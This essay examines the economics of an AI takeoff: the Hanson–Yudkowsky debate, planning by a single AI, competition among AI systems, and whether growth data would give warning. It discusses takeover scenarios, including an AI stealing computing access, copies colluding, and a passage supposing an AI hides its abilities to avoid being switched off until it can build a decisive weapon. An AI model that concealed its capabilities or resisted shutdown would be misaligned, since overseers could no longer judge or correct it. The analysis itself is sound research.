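Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin with a variety of designs and then converge on a few standards. He distinguished a system's *architecture*, its basic design, from its *content*, the many separate pieces of knowledge and skill within it. If AI improves mostly by accumulating content, developers who share standards can build on each other's work, and the whole industry may grow very quickly without one project getting far ahead. But if a few architectural insights make a huge difference, whoever finds them first might get far ahead. By the end of the debate, Hanson thought their main disagreement was about locality, meaning whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest.

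They also disagreed about whether economics was the right tool. Hanson preferred ideas that hundreds of researchers had already tested on familiar cases. He argued that it is easy to invent a theory in which growth explodes, just as it is easy to write a business plan in which sales do. Yudkowsky objected that in Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers, the machines were cheaper than people but never faster. Speed matters because, as Trammell also argues, much research has to be done in sequence. Hanson replied that simple growth models normally combine the number, speed and skill of workers into one quantity. Yudkowsky had found a gap in Hanson's model, but further economic modeling could fill it, as Trammell's model of parallel research shows.

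Much also depends on what developers believe. Yudkowsky described three possible situations. If progress is smooth enough, nobody can dominate, even if developers keep their work secret. If it is steeper, a leader can pull ahead only if it keeps its work secret. If progress comes in sudden jumps, the next discovery may let somebody take over even after years of sharing. Hanson warned that belief in a winner-takes-all race can be self-fulfilling, because developers who expect one will stop sharing. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen in the second situation, but thought AI belonged in the third.

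### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky framed the disagreement as a question about investment, asking how much an AI system can improve itself by applying its own thinking to the task. He illustrated the possible answers with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new ones without counting the delayed ones, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

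Investments in AI software also produce returns much sooner than investments in chips. In Yudkowsky's explosive scenario, returns are high and delays are short. The AI rewrites its code, or buys or steals access to more computers, and becomes able to design new physical technology before it needs its own chip factory.

Yudkowsky calls the other extreme a fizzle. Returns fall so quickly that millions of AI systems as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one would. He associates an intermediate scenario with Hanson, in which returns are high enough for steady growth but each AI is a tiny part of the world economy. Each AI gets most of its improvements from others, so trade remains essential. In the explosive scenario, the first AI to pass the threshold may stop needing its trading partners before they have a comparable system.

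Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns came partly from human evolution. Our ancestors did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* into modern humans as they had taken to reach *Homo erectus*, and our brains are only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. In the debate, Hanson answered that the factor of four was far from enough to show that returns do not diminish. The comparison is weak evidence about AI in any case, because evolution and engineering find improvements in very different ways.

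### What progress since 2008 supports

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares their predictions with progress up to GPT-4 and concludes that Hanson's were somewhat more accurate. Most developers had settled on one design, the transformer, so an improvement to it could help with speech, images and text. Progress had depended on enormous compute, whereas Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop computer. Language models learn from much of what people have written, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content.

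Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before emulations of scanned human brains, which Hanson had thought slightly more likely to come first. He was also right to dismiss Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson considered promising. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that AI could learn without human content. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most of what people do.

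Some readers disputed the verdict on sharing. One pointed out that two language models still cannot directly exchange what they have learned, although a developer can train one on the other's output. Another noted that developers mostly train new models without reusing anything from old ones. Hanson was right that researchers would share methods, but Yudkowsky was largely right that AI systems would struggle to share their internal knowledge. Shared methods have been enough to keep the leading laboratories' models similar in ability as of late 2026, and the best downloadable models are only some months behind.

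A lag of a few months would matter much more in a fast takeoff. Suppose a rival is three months behind. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as the rival's. If it doubles every two weeks, the leader's is about 90 times as efficient. Rivals could keep the gap from widening this much only if they also learned from the leader faster. That might become harder, because a laboratory whose researchers are AI systems publishes only what it chooses to and has fewer employees who could take ideas elsewhere. Several laboratories will probably be close in capability when a takeoff begins, but they may not stay close if it is fast.

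### How a single planner would use scarce resources

Suppose that one AI system does end up controlling everything. It divides its resources between research, which it values at 3 per unit, and robot work, which it values at 2. A unit of research takes one unit of energy and two chips. A unit of robot work takes one of each. With 100 units of energy and 150 chips, the system has to choose the amount of research, x, and of robot work, y, that maximise

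3x + 2y

while keeping within its limits:

x + y ≤ 100 for energy

2x + y ≤ 150 for chips

The best plan is 50 units each of research and robot work, worth 250. Doing only research would use up the chips after 75 units, worth 225, and doing only robot work would use up the energy after 100 units, worth 200. The table shows how the best plan changes with the supply of energy and chips.

| Energy | Chips | Best plan | Total value |
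|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 50 research, 50 robot work | 250 |
| 101 | 150 | 49 research, 52 robot work | 251 |
| 100 | 151 | 51 research, 49 robot work | 251 |
| 200 | 150 | 0 research, 150 robot work | 300 |

One more unit of either resource raises the total by 1. Economists call this increase the resource's *shadow price*, which is the value of one more unit to whoever is allocating it, with or without a market. If the supply of energy doubles, some of it goes unused and its shadow price falls to zero. The shadow price of a chip then rises to 2, because only chips now limit the plan.

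Shadow prices help the system judge new projects. Starting from the original plan, a project that needs two units of energy and one chip would use resources worth 3. If the project is worth only 2.5, the system should reject it, because diverting those resources from research and robot work would lose more value than the project adds.

Hayek, who opposed central planning, argued that even a single mind with all the facts would have to attach a number to every scarce resource, representing its value. Otherwise it would have to solve the whole problem again after every small change. A superintelligence might be able to do that, but its plan would still imply shadow prices. If another chip were worth 2 in one laboratory and 1 in another, moving a chip to the laboratory where it was worth more would improve the plan. An efficient planner keeps moving chips until no such gain is left. The rule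 is less exact for things that come only in large units, such as power stations, because the planner cannot move half of one.

So scarcity and opportunity cost would still exist without markets. But the values of 3 and 2 come from the AI system's goals. If those goals give no weight to whether people have electricity, a hospital's need for power has no effect on the plan. In a market, a hospital with money can bid for power, which raises the price for everyone else. Economic theory would still describe how the planner uses energy, but the shadow price of energy would not reflect what people need.

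### Whether AI could plan an economy

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, trace the dispute over central planning to Ludwig von Mises, who claimed in 1920 that planners could not use factories and machines efficiently if the state owned them all, because they would have no genuine market prices. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set prices itself. Hayek's essay answered them by arguing that the board would never have the knowledge it needed.

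Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens Hayek's answer in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that a distant office can use. A shopkeeper once knew better than any head office which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but a retailer can now learn this from its sales records. AI can also process far more information than a person, whose conscious reasoning may handle as little as 60 bits a second.

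Their model shows how these changes could affect who should own a business. Imagine a chain of N cafés whose head office can keep track of only K of them. Coordinating the cafés multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ. A manager working alone could still obtain a share α of the value that the same effort has in partnership with head office. If head office has the necessary local knowledge, it is more efficient for it to own all the cafés whenever

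λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

If head office can follow only 20 of 100 cafés and α is 0.5, coordination must make effort about 7.6 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets head office follow all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.5. Central ownership may still be better below the threshold.

Some companies moved toward central planning decades ago. In the 1980s a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's central managers choose what each of its shops will stock. But these companies plan using prices from outside markets, such as the cost of flour or a lorry. A planner for the whole economy would have to work out all such values itself.

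More computing power would not supply every fact a planner needs. Nobody knows whether customers will like a new kind of café until somebody opens one, and people may exaggerate how much they want something if that gets them more of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that AI may handle rare situations badly because it has little data on them. Messages also take time to travel, so a drone in combat or a rover on Mars has to make some decisions for itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig nevertheless expect much more centralisation, partly because AI will probably overcome some of these limits.

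The planning task would also grow as the planner became more capable. An economy run by millions of AI systems would produce far more new inventions and plans than today's, and a central system could not reproduce all their reasoning without using about as much compute as they do. It would have to leave many decisions to them. It could coordinate those decisions by telling each system the current shadow prices of chips and energy and letting it choose how to act on them. A planned AI economy might therefore use prices internally, even if nobody owned anything or earned a profit.

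Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think local decisions may work better in turbulent periods, and a fast takeoff would be extremely turbulent. AI will probably allow much larger organisations than people can manage, but the case for planning everything centrally is weaker, particularly during the takeoff.

### Markets made up of AI systems

If several AI systems of similar strength traded with each other, economic models might describe them better than they describe people. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving AI systems would tend to become like the rational agents of economics textbooks, with consistent preferences and a clear goal to maximise.

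His reason was that inconsistent preferences cost money. Suppose a system prefers energy to chips, chips to data, and data to energy, and will pay a small fee to swap what it has for something it prefers. A trader can sell it chips for its data, energy for its chips, and data for its energy. The system ends up with the data it started with and has paid three fees. People who notice a habit like this often find it hard to change, but an AI system could rewrite its own preferences.

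The argument applies less well to AI systems that developers train and that cannot freely redesign themselves. Their choices can change with the wording of a question. Even a fully consistent system need not behave like a profit-seeking firm. It might always obey its owner, or refuse to trade with anyone who lies. Economists would have to know its goals to predict what it would buy and sell.

Hanson suggested using competition to predict what AIs will prefer. If many kinds of AI compete over a long time, those whose preferences help them multiply will eventually control most resources. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to triple a system's resources or cut them to a fifth. On average it multiplies them by 1.6, so a system that cares only about the average will accept it. But one win and one loss together leave the system with only 60 percent of its original resources, and if it keeps accepting,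 it will almost certainly lose nearly everything. Hanson therefore expected competition to favour systems that are cautious about risks to all their resources at once.

Carl Shulman, who took part in the debate, objected that a struggle for the whole solar system might happen only once. A system could then value a 1 percent chance of winning everything as highly as a guaranteed hundredth of it. Hanson replied that even this struggle would be one of many risks over a very long future. But a fast takeoff might allow few rounds of competition before one system won, so selection would have little time to make the survivors cautious. The goals developers gave their systems would then matter more.

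Copying AI systems makes it hard to count competitors. In a standard model of competition, each seller chooses how much to produce. Suppose a good costs 10 per unit to make and its price is 100 minus the total quantity for sale. With 99 independent sellers, the price is about 10.90. If all 99 are copies of one AI system with a common goal, they will restrict their output together and charge 55, as a monopoly would. Copies that faithfully serve different owners may still compete. Regulators would therefore have to consider whose goals the systems serve as well as how many systems there are.

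Separate AI systems might also merge. Yudkowsky mentioned agreements that AI systems could enforce by examining each other's code. Two systems might go further and build a successor that gives fixed weights to both of their goals, with more weight on the goals of the system with more bargaining power. Planning within the successor would then replace trade between them, as it does when two firms merge in Coase's theory. If enough systems merged, the economy could end up with a single planner even if no system had ever been far ahead of the others.

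## Whether models built on past economies carry over

The standard model of competition predicts far too low a price when the sellers are copies of one AI system with a common goal. The error comes from the model's assumption that each seller is a separate competitor, not from its mathematics. Economists rarely mention this assumption because it is so obviously true of human businesses.

Some critics think that most economic work on advanced AI depends on unstated assumptions like this one. A model reduces an economy of millions of people to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Economists usually solve the equations correctly. Deciding what to leave out is harder, and they learned how to do that by studying economies made up of people. The critics accept that the resulting simplifications worked for earlier technologies. Enthusiasts thought the internet would remake society by giving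 people free access to most human knowledge, and economists were mostly right to expect less. But AI as capable as people could break assumptions that still held after the internet arrived.

### Assumptions that hold among people

Economic models usually assume that courts enforce property rights, that nobody can copy a worker, and that labour and capital are distinct. They also assume that people do all the consuming. A firm's profit matters in these models because some person eventually spends it. If AI systems owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending would count as consumption too. Suppose people's consumption fell from 100 to 50 while AI systems' consumption rose from zero to 950. An economist who looked only at total consumption would see a tenfold rise and miss that people's consumption had halved.

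Models also tend to take people's preferences as given and fairly stable. The critics compare people dealing with a much more capable AI to small children with their parents, who can often change what a child wants just by explaining or suggesting something. Such influence would undermine the usual way of measuring whether a purchase makes somebody better off, which compares the price with what the buyer is willing to pay. Suppose a woman would pay up to $10 a month for a service, but up to $50 after talking to a persuasive AI. If she buys it for $30, she gains $20 a month by her new preferences but loses $20 by her old ones. Economists have studied how parents shape their children's preferences, but this work rarely influences models of growth.

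Both problems come from what AI can do. Persuasive AI, or AI that spends money on its own goals, would cause the same difficulty even if it took fifty years to arrive, although economists would have more time to notice and change their models.

### How much ten doubtful assumptions matter

The critics illustrate the danger with some arithmetic. Suppose a prediction relies on ten assumptions, any of which would reverse the result if it were false, and each has a 60 percent chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is

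0.6^10 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 percent. Somebody who found every assumption reasonable could end up trusting an analysis that applies in only one case out of 165.

Multiplying the chances like this is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and they probably aren't. If governments stay in control of AI, property is more likely to be secure, people are more likely to remain the main consumers, and laws are more likely to limit manipulation. Suppose governments have a 50 percent chance of staying in control, and each assumption has a 95 percent chance of being true if they do and a 25 percent chance if they don't. Each assumption still has a 60 percent chance overall, but the chance that all ten are true is about 30 percent, fifty times as high as before.

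Assumptions can also conflict with each other. An economist might argue that people will keep well-paid jobs because AI is scarce, and also that output will soar because companies can copy AI cheaply. Each claim is plausible, but they are unlikely to both be true.

A prediction can also be right when its assumptions are wrong. If the question is whether wages will rise or fall, and each false assumption reverses the answer, two false assumptions cancel out. With ten independent assumptions, each 60 percent likely to be true, the answer would be right almost exactly half the time. That is much higher than the 0.6 percent chance that all ten are true, but it is no better than a coin toss, so the critics would still be right to ignore the model.

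The arithmetic is therefore a reason to be wary of long chains of assumptions, but 0.6 percent isn't a good estimate of how often economists will be right. That figure matters less than how many of the assumptions a particular conclusion needs.

### Conclusions that survive

Even some readers sympathetic to the critics complained that the critics had not shown which published conclusions would fail. Predictions of explosive growth don't seem to depend on who consumes the output. Binder's calculation of how fast an automated economy could double, for example, depends on how much of the output is consumed, but not on whether people or AI systems consume it. The prediction that workers' share of income will shrink still holds for a similar reason, but a prediction that people will become rich does not, because it depends on how much of the output they receive. Trammell and Patel's prediction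 about which families will own nearly everything could also easily fail, because it depends on somebody enforcing those families' claims for decades.

Defenders of ordinary economics sometimes use both kinds of argument at once. In February 2026, Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI causes mass layoffs, mortgage defaults and 10 percent unemployment by 2028. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) replies that AI requires no new economics. One of its points is that all output is income to somebody. If workers' share of income falls from 56 to 46 percent, the other ten points go to the owners of capital, who spend or invest them. This is true by definition, so it would hold in any takeoff.

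It also points out that cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers. They made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers moved into sales and customer service because the machines could not do that work. The example is good evidence about technology that replaces some of a worker's tasks, but weak evidence about AI that can do all of them. Economic Forces confines its claim that comparative advantage still matters to the present and the next few years, when there will still be plenty of work for people.

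The critics accept narrow models but object when people repeat narrow results as general forecasts. They recommend either following every important consideration, even into politics or military technology, or answering a small question and saying clearly where the answer stops applying. They would ask anyone who models an economy with advanced AI whether AI systems own capital in the model, how the model treats those systems' spending, and what kind of government keeps property secure.

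### The Lucas critique

Economists have had a similar worry for half a century. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that statistical models estimated from past data could not show what a new policy would do. The equations in such a model summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect to happen. When a policy changes those expectations, people decide differently, and the old equations no longer describe their decisions.

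Models based on past data once implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But when people come to expect higher inflation, they ask for higher wages and set higher prices, so the benefit to employment disappears.

In one of Lucas's examples, people base their spending mainly on the income they expect to last. Suppose they spend 90 percent of their lasting income, but only a third of the past variation in incomes came from lasting changes, and the rest came from things like bonuses and short periods without work. An economist studying this data would find that people who lost $1,000 of income cut their spending by only about $300. If AI then lowered wages permanently and people realised it, they would cut their spending by about $900 per $1,000 lost. The economist's estimate, though accurate for the past, would understate the fall in spending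 by two-thirds.

Forecasters often cope with change by re-estimating their equations. Lucas observed that they mostly ignored data from before 1947 and adjusted their equations whenever recent predictions had all been too high or all too low. He admired the good short-term forecasts this produced, but pointed out that they were no evidence that the models could predict the effects of something new.

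Frequent re-estimation works because people usually adapt slowly. In a slow takeoff, it might keep economists' estimates reasonably up to date. In a fast one, the quantities being estimated could change more between two rounds of data than they used to in a decade. This failure therefore comes mostly from speed, unlike the failures of assumptions about consumers and preferences.

Many economists responded to Lucas by basing their models on things they thought policy would not change, mainly people's preferences and available technology. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) argues that these models are open to the same objection, and that economists should distrust forecasts from any statistical model with unstable parameters. Advanced AI would be an especially hard case for models based on preferences and technology, because it would change technology quickly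 and might change preferences too.

### A forecast from 2024

Daron Acemoglu's forecast of a modest boost to growth shows how quickly the numbers in a model can age. It comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which first appeared as a working paper in 2024. The forecast uses a result called Hulten's theorem, by which a small saving on some tasks raises the productivity of the whole economy in proportion to those tasks' share of costs. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the calculation as a product of four numbers:

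productivity gain ≈ share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth automating × labour's share of costs × saving per task

Acemoglu took the first number from ratings of which tasks language models of the GPT-4 generation could help with, and the second from a study of the cost of automating visual tasks. The saving per task is an average from two early experiments, one with customer-service agents and one with people doing writing tasks. The right-hand column of the table shows the same formula's result with higher numbers, chosen only for illustration.

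| | Acemoglu, for the next ten years | With higher numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do, weighted by wages | 20 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of those worth automating | 23 percent | 80 percent |
| Labour's share of costs | about 55 percent | 55 percent |
| Saving in labour costs per task | 27 percent | 50 percent |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7 percent | 11 percent |

Progress in AI has since made at least three of the four numbers out of date for some kinds of work. *Sci-fi economics*, a 2024 blog post, pointed out that the customer-service experiment had used a very early model, and that companies were more likely to automate such work completely than to give staff an assistant. AI agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which the ratings from the GPT-4 generation did not account for. AI has also become cheaper since Acemoglu made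 his estimate, so far more tasks are now worth automating.

None of this shows the right-hand column is correct. Much work is still physical, and a saving on one task may have little effect on the final product, as Demirer and colleagues found with software. Acemoglu's formula includes the full saving on each task, so it can overstate the benefit when one task speeds up much more than the tasks around it.

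A more basic limit is that the formula cannot predict a gain above 55 percent, or about 4.5 percent a year for ten years, whatever numbers are put into it. That is the gain it gives if AI can do every task and labour costs nothing. The limit exists because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. The formula also leaves out any speed-up in research and the machines that an economy could build if it no longer needed workers to run them. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important ones. It suggests that even a moderate change in how researchers use computing could double the growth rate of productivity. US productivity in this sense has recently grown by about 1 percent a year, so doubling that rate would add roughly 14 times as much as Acemoglu estimates for AI.

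Someone who believes that a takeoff is impossible can still use the formula to estimate the effects of AI over the next few years. It can't serve as evidence against a takeoff, because it assumes that nothing like one will happen. *Sci-fi economics* disagrees with the paper's conclusions but praises it because Acemoglu wrote the assumptions down, so readers can see which numbers are out of date and replace them.

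### What economists expect from very capable AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked forecasters to separate AI's future capabilities from its effects on the economy. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

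Participants considered three scenarios for what AI can do at the end of 2030, regardless of how widely people use it. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person up to five days. In the rapid one, AI can surpass the best people at most mental work, do years of research in months or days, and run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world and do the most dexterous factory work. In all three scenarios, a capability counts only if AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more.

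Economists put the chance of the rapid scenario at 14 percent on average. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US growth. The 2030 figures are averages for 2025 to 2029, and the 2050 figures are averages for 2045 to 2049.

| | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth in 2050, all scenarios considered | Growth in 2030 if rapid | Growth in 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 3.5 percent |
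| AI experts | 16 percent | 3.0 percent | 3.7 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 13 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Public | 18 percent | 2.8 percent | 3.5 percent | 4.5 percent |

The 2030 figures are weak evidence about the effects of very capable AI, because they cover the years before the date for which the scenario describes it. The 2050 figures are a better test. Economists expect AI that surpasses people at most things to produce slightly less growth than the postwar boom, when the United States grew by about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973. They also expect 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62 percent now, and an unemployment rate of only 6 percent.

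These medians come with a lot of uncertainty. The typical economist gave a range of 1 to 7 percent for growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario, with a one in five chance that growth would fall outside it. AI experts disagreed with each other much more than economists did, and a quarter of the AI experts had a central forecast of 10 percent or more.

The sample also has weaknesses. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers classed as well known. When Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced and North American economists, who were underrepresented, the rapid forecast for 2050 fell from 4.0 to 3.5 percent.

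### Whether they disagree about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about the economic effects of AI mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they broke down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario for AI progress, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario was likely.

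Part of the reason is that economists expect growth to differ so little between the scenarios. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario a 5 percent chance and another gives it 25 percent, but both think it would add one percentage point to growth. Their growth forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. If both thought it would add 20 points, their forecasts would differ by 4. Disagreement about AI progress can therefore look unimportant because a group expects even rapid progress to have modest effects, and it would matter much more if the group expected large ones.

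Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people may imagine different things when they read the same scenario. Someone could forecast lower growth because they doubt that robots will improve as quickly as software, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about economics. But participants' written explanations suggest that they mostly understood the scenarios in similar ways. The survey is good evidence that many economists would still expect fairly ordinary growth even if they became convinced that AI was about to surpass people.

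### Knowledge of bottlenecks, or habit

Economists may expect this because they know things about economies that AI researchers overlook. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, lists the reasons economists gave in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. An ageing population, less immigration, trade wars and political unrest could all hold growth back. Some economists also lowered their forecasts for the rapid scenario because it might end in war or social collapse.

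Several of these reasons explain a slow start better than slow growth in the late 2040s. By then, companies would have had at least 15 years to build power stations and factories. An ageing population limits growth much less if machines can do the work. That leaves slow adoption as the most important reason, and economists seem to expect it to be very slow. Even in the rapid scenario, their median forecast is that generative AI will assist with only 62 percent of working hours in 2050.

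The economists' forecasts imply that the US economy in 2050 would be about 40 percent larger in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. In the simple bottleneck model, if AI did unlimited work on the tasks it had taken over and the elasticity of substitution between tasks was 0.5, a 40 percent gain would mean that those tasks had made up only 29 percent of costs. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, they would have made up about 55 percent. AI in the rapid scenario could do nearly everything by the end of 2030, so for the forecasts to hold, people would have to leave a large part of the economy unautomated for another two decades.

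A delay of two decades across most of the economy is possible, since electrification took longer and governments might protect many jobs by law. But it is a strong assumption to build into a median forecast. The software company that He and colleagues studied doubled its output of code changes in ten months, and a firm that left cheap and reliable machines unused for twenty years would risk losing its customers to a competitor that used them.

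Alternatively, economists may rely too much on the past. Karger and colleagues raise this possibility because their survey displayed historical growth rates prominently next to the questions. In a similar survey in February 2026, respondents gave higher probabilities of rapid AI progress but almost the same economic forecasts. People who start from the historical growth rate and adjust it slightly would answer this way, but so would people who firmly believe in bottlenecks.

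The superforecasters' agreement with the economists adds less support than it may seem to. Most of them earned the title by predicting geopolitical events in a tournament that scored their accuracy each year, and that skill may not carry over to forecasting growth twenty years ahead in an economy unlike any before it. Some of the participants who expected the most growth wrote that by then US GDP might no longer be a meaningful measure, or that the United States might no longer exist.

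Both explanations are probably partly true. Economists are right that adoption and construction take time, and people who expect explosive growth as soon as AI reaches human level often underestimate this. But some economists argued that growth above 10 percent is unlikely because no developed country has ever sustained it. This record is weak evidence about the rapid scenario, because none of those countries had machines that could do nearly all of their work.

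## Whether growth figures and financial markets would give warning

If economists cannot reliably forecast the effects of a takeoff, governments might prefer to wait to respond until one shows up in economic data. Growth figures record what an economy has already produced, but the prices of long-term bonds depend on what investors expect over the next few decades, so financial markets could in principle react years earlier.

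### Christiano's case for an early warning

Under the test Christiano proposed in 2018, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, more than five times today's rate, so it would be obvious. Suppose annual growth rises from 10 percent to 11, 12.5, 14, 17, 20, 25, 33, 50 and finally 100 percent. Output doubles over the four years that begin with 14 percent growth, and two more years pass before the year in which it doubles again. A government that took the first year of 10 percent growth as a warning would have eight years to act before the one-year doubling began.

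Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why Christiano expects AI's economic effects to build gradually. Anyone who can build a remarkable machine could probably have built a slightly worse but still very valuable one a little earlier. AI that can make the world economy grow unusually fast should therefore come before AI that can double it in a year. This argument has some historical support, since British output rose smoothly through the Industrial Revolution and chess programs improved gradually for decades.

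### Why growth might stay ordinary until the end

Yudkowsky, who mainly expects ordinary growth until everyone suddenly dies, debated this with Christiano in late 2021. One of his objections was that useful AI may be slow to reach the market. For example, a self-driving car adds nothing to GDP until regulators allow it on the road, but waiting for approval wouldn't delay an AI system that tries to seize power. He has seriously suggested that the world could end before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car.

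An AI system might also hide its abilities. If it expected people to switch it off once they knew how close it was to building a decisive weapon, it would do better to seem less capable for another year. Economic growth would then stay below what the system's abilities allowed until it no longer needed to hide them.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a slightly worse version of something is always nearly as valuable. No earlier bomb had a tenth of the effect of the first nuclear bomb, and chimpanzees have much of the human brain's design but none of human technology. Astral Codex Ten calculates that the step from chimpanzee-like ancestors to people took about seven million of the last 500 million years of evolution, which is proportionally equal to about one year of AI's history since 1955.

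Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make tools or do science, so a small change could suddenly make their descendants much better at both. AI companies do select for useful abilities, and would quickly adopt any simple change that made their product ten times better. This is a good answer to the chimpanzee comparison, but not to the points about regulation and concealment, because the profit motive cannot make a regulator work faster or an AI system more honest.

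Other critics of Christiano's test argue that, for safety, people should watch for the *point of no return*, after which they can no longer prevent a catastrophe, instead of watching output, whatever its path. More capable AI would bring about both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different abilities and come after different delays. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace shop assistants, yet a political faction might find it cheap. Replacing workers throughout the economy also takes time, because it requires new factories and robots, while a coup may take only days.

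Critics of output as a measure point to the European conquest of the Americas. Hernán Cortés took about two years to conquer the Aztec Empire, and by 1700 European powers controlled much of the Americas, but world output did not start growing much faster until the nineteenth century. Defenders can reply that there was an earlier sign in the leading countries. Britain's population more than doubled between 1500 and 1700, which was fast for the time. But the Aztecs had already been conquered by 1700, and few people then would have recognised this growth as the start of something new.

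Growth could also rise long before the point of no return, if AI spread quickly through the economy but remained too weak to threaten anyone. Growth figures are therefore an unreliable warning, which could come too early or too late.

### When a small sector grows very fast

Even steady progress can give little warning if AI starts as a tiny part of the economy. Christiano, replying to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, calculated how fast AI would have to grow for this to matter. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is AI output plus everything else. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles in a single year when AI goes from matching the rest of the economy to producing three times as much. Total output also roughly doubles over the four years before that. Tripling every year is therefore about the boundary between a slow and a fast takeoff.

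The table extends this calculation to other growth rates, with the rest of the economy held constant. The last column gives the time from the start of the first 12 months with 10 percent growth to the start of the first 12 months in which output doubles.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output as a share of the rest when the one-year doubling starts | Growth of total output over the previous four years | Time from first 10 percent growth to doubling |
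|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200 percent | 185 percent | 3.6 years |
| 3-fold | 100 percent | 98 percent | 2.7 years |
| 4-fold | 50 percent | 50 percent | 1.9 years |
| 10-fold | 12.5 percent | 12.5 percent | 1.0 years |

If AI output grows tenfold a year, statisticians will have only just finished measuring the economy's first year of 10 percent growth when the economy starts to double. The figures would come too late because the growth is so fast. If the same AI sector grew by 20 percent a year, it would take over the economy just as completely, but people would see it coming for decades.

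Christiano thought AI's output was already growing more than threefold a year, but expected several things to slow a takeoff. People and AI may produce more together than separately, which makes early AI more valuable. AI companies also cannot add chips as fast as they can copy software. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff by his own test at 40 to 50 percent, up from 30 percent when he first proposed the test. Most of that probability was on takeoffs that barely met it.

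### Growth figures up to late 2026

AI has become far more capable in the past two years, but its effect on output is still small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026.

Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of US GDP. That is 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of the increase is imported equipment, which adds to the output of the countries that make it rather than to US output. The boom in AI shares has also made shareholders richer, so they spend more. Furman estimates that construction and the stock market have together raised GDP by about 0.6 percent.

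Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. That figure includes imported equipment, and it does not show how much the economy would have grown without the boom. Furman thought that interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower in that case, so other industries would have grown more.

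The 0.3 percent estimate comes from the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. Furman warns in *What If?* that this model tends to show small responses, partly because its parameters reflect calm periods. The estimate also counts only companies' spending on AI, not any productivity gain from using it. Furman sees signs of such a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has older causes.

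So AI can become much more capable while the economy grows at an almost normal rate, as Yudkowsky expected. But Christiano claimed only that growth would rise well before AI could double the economy in a year, not that it would rise as soon as AI improved. If that doubling is still a decade away, both of them would predict ordinary growth in 2026. Companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on systems far short of superintelligence, which fits Christiano's view that weaker AI is already worth a lot.

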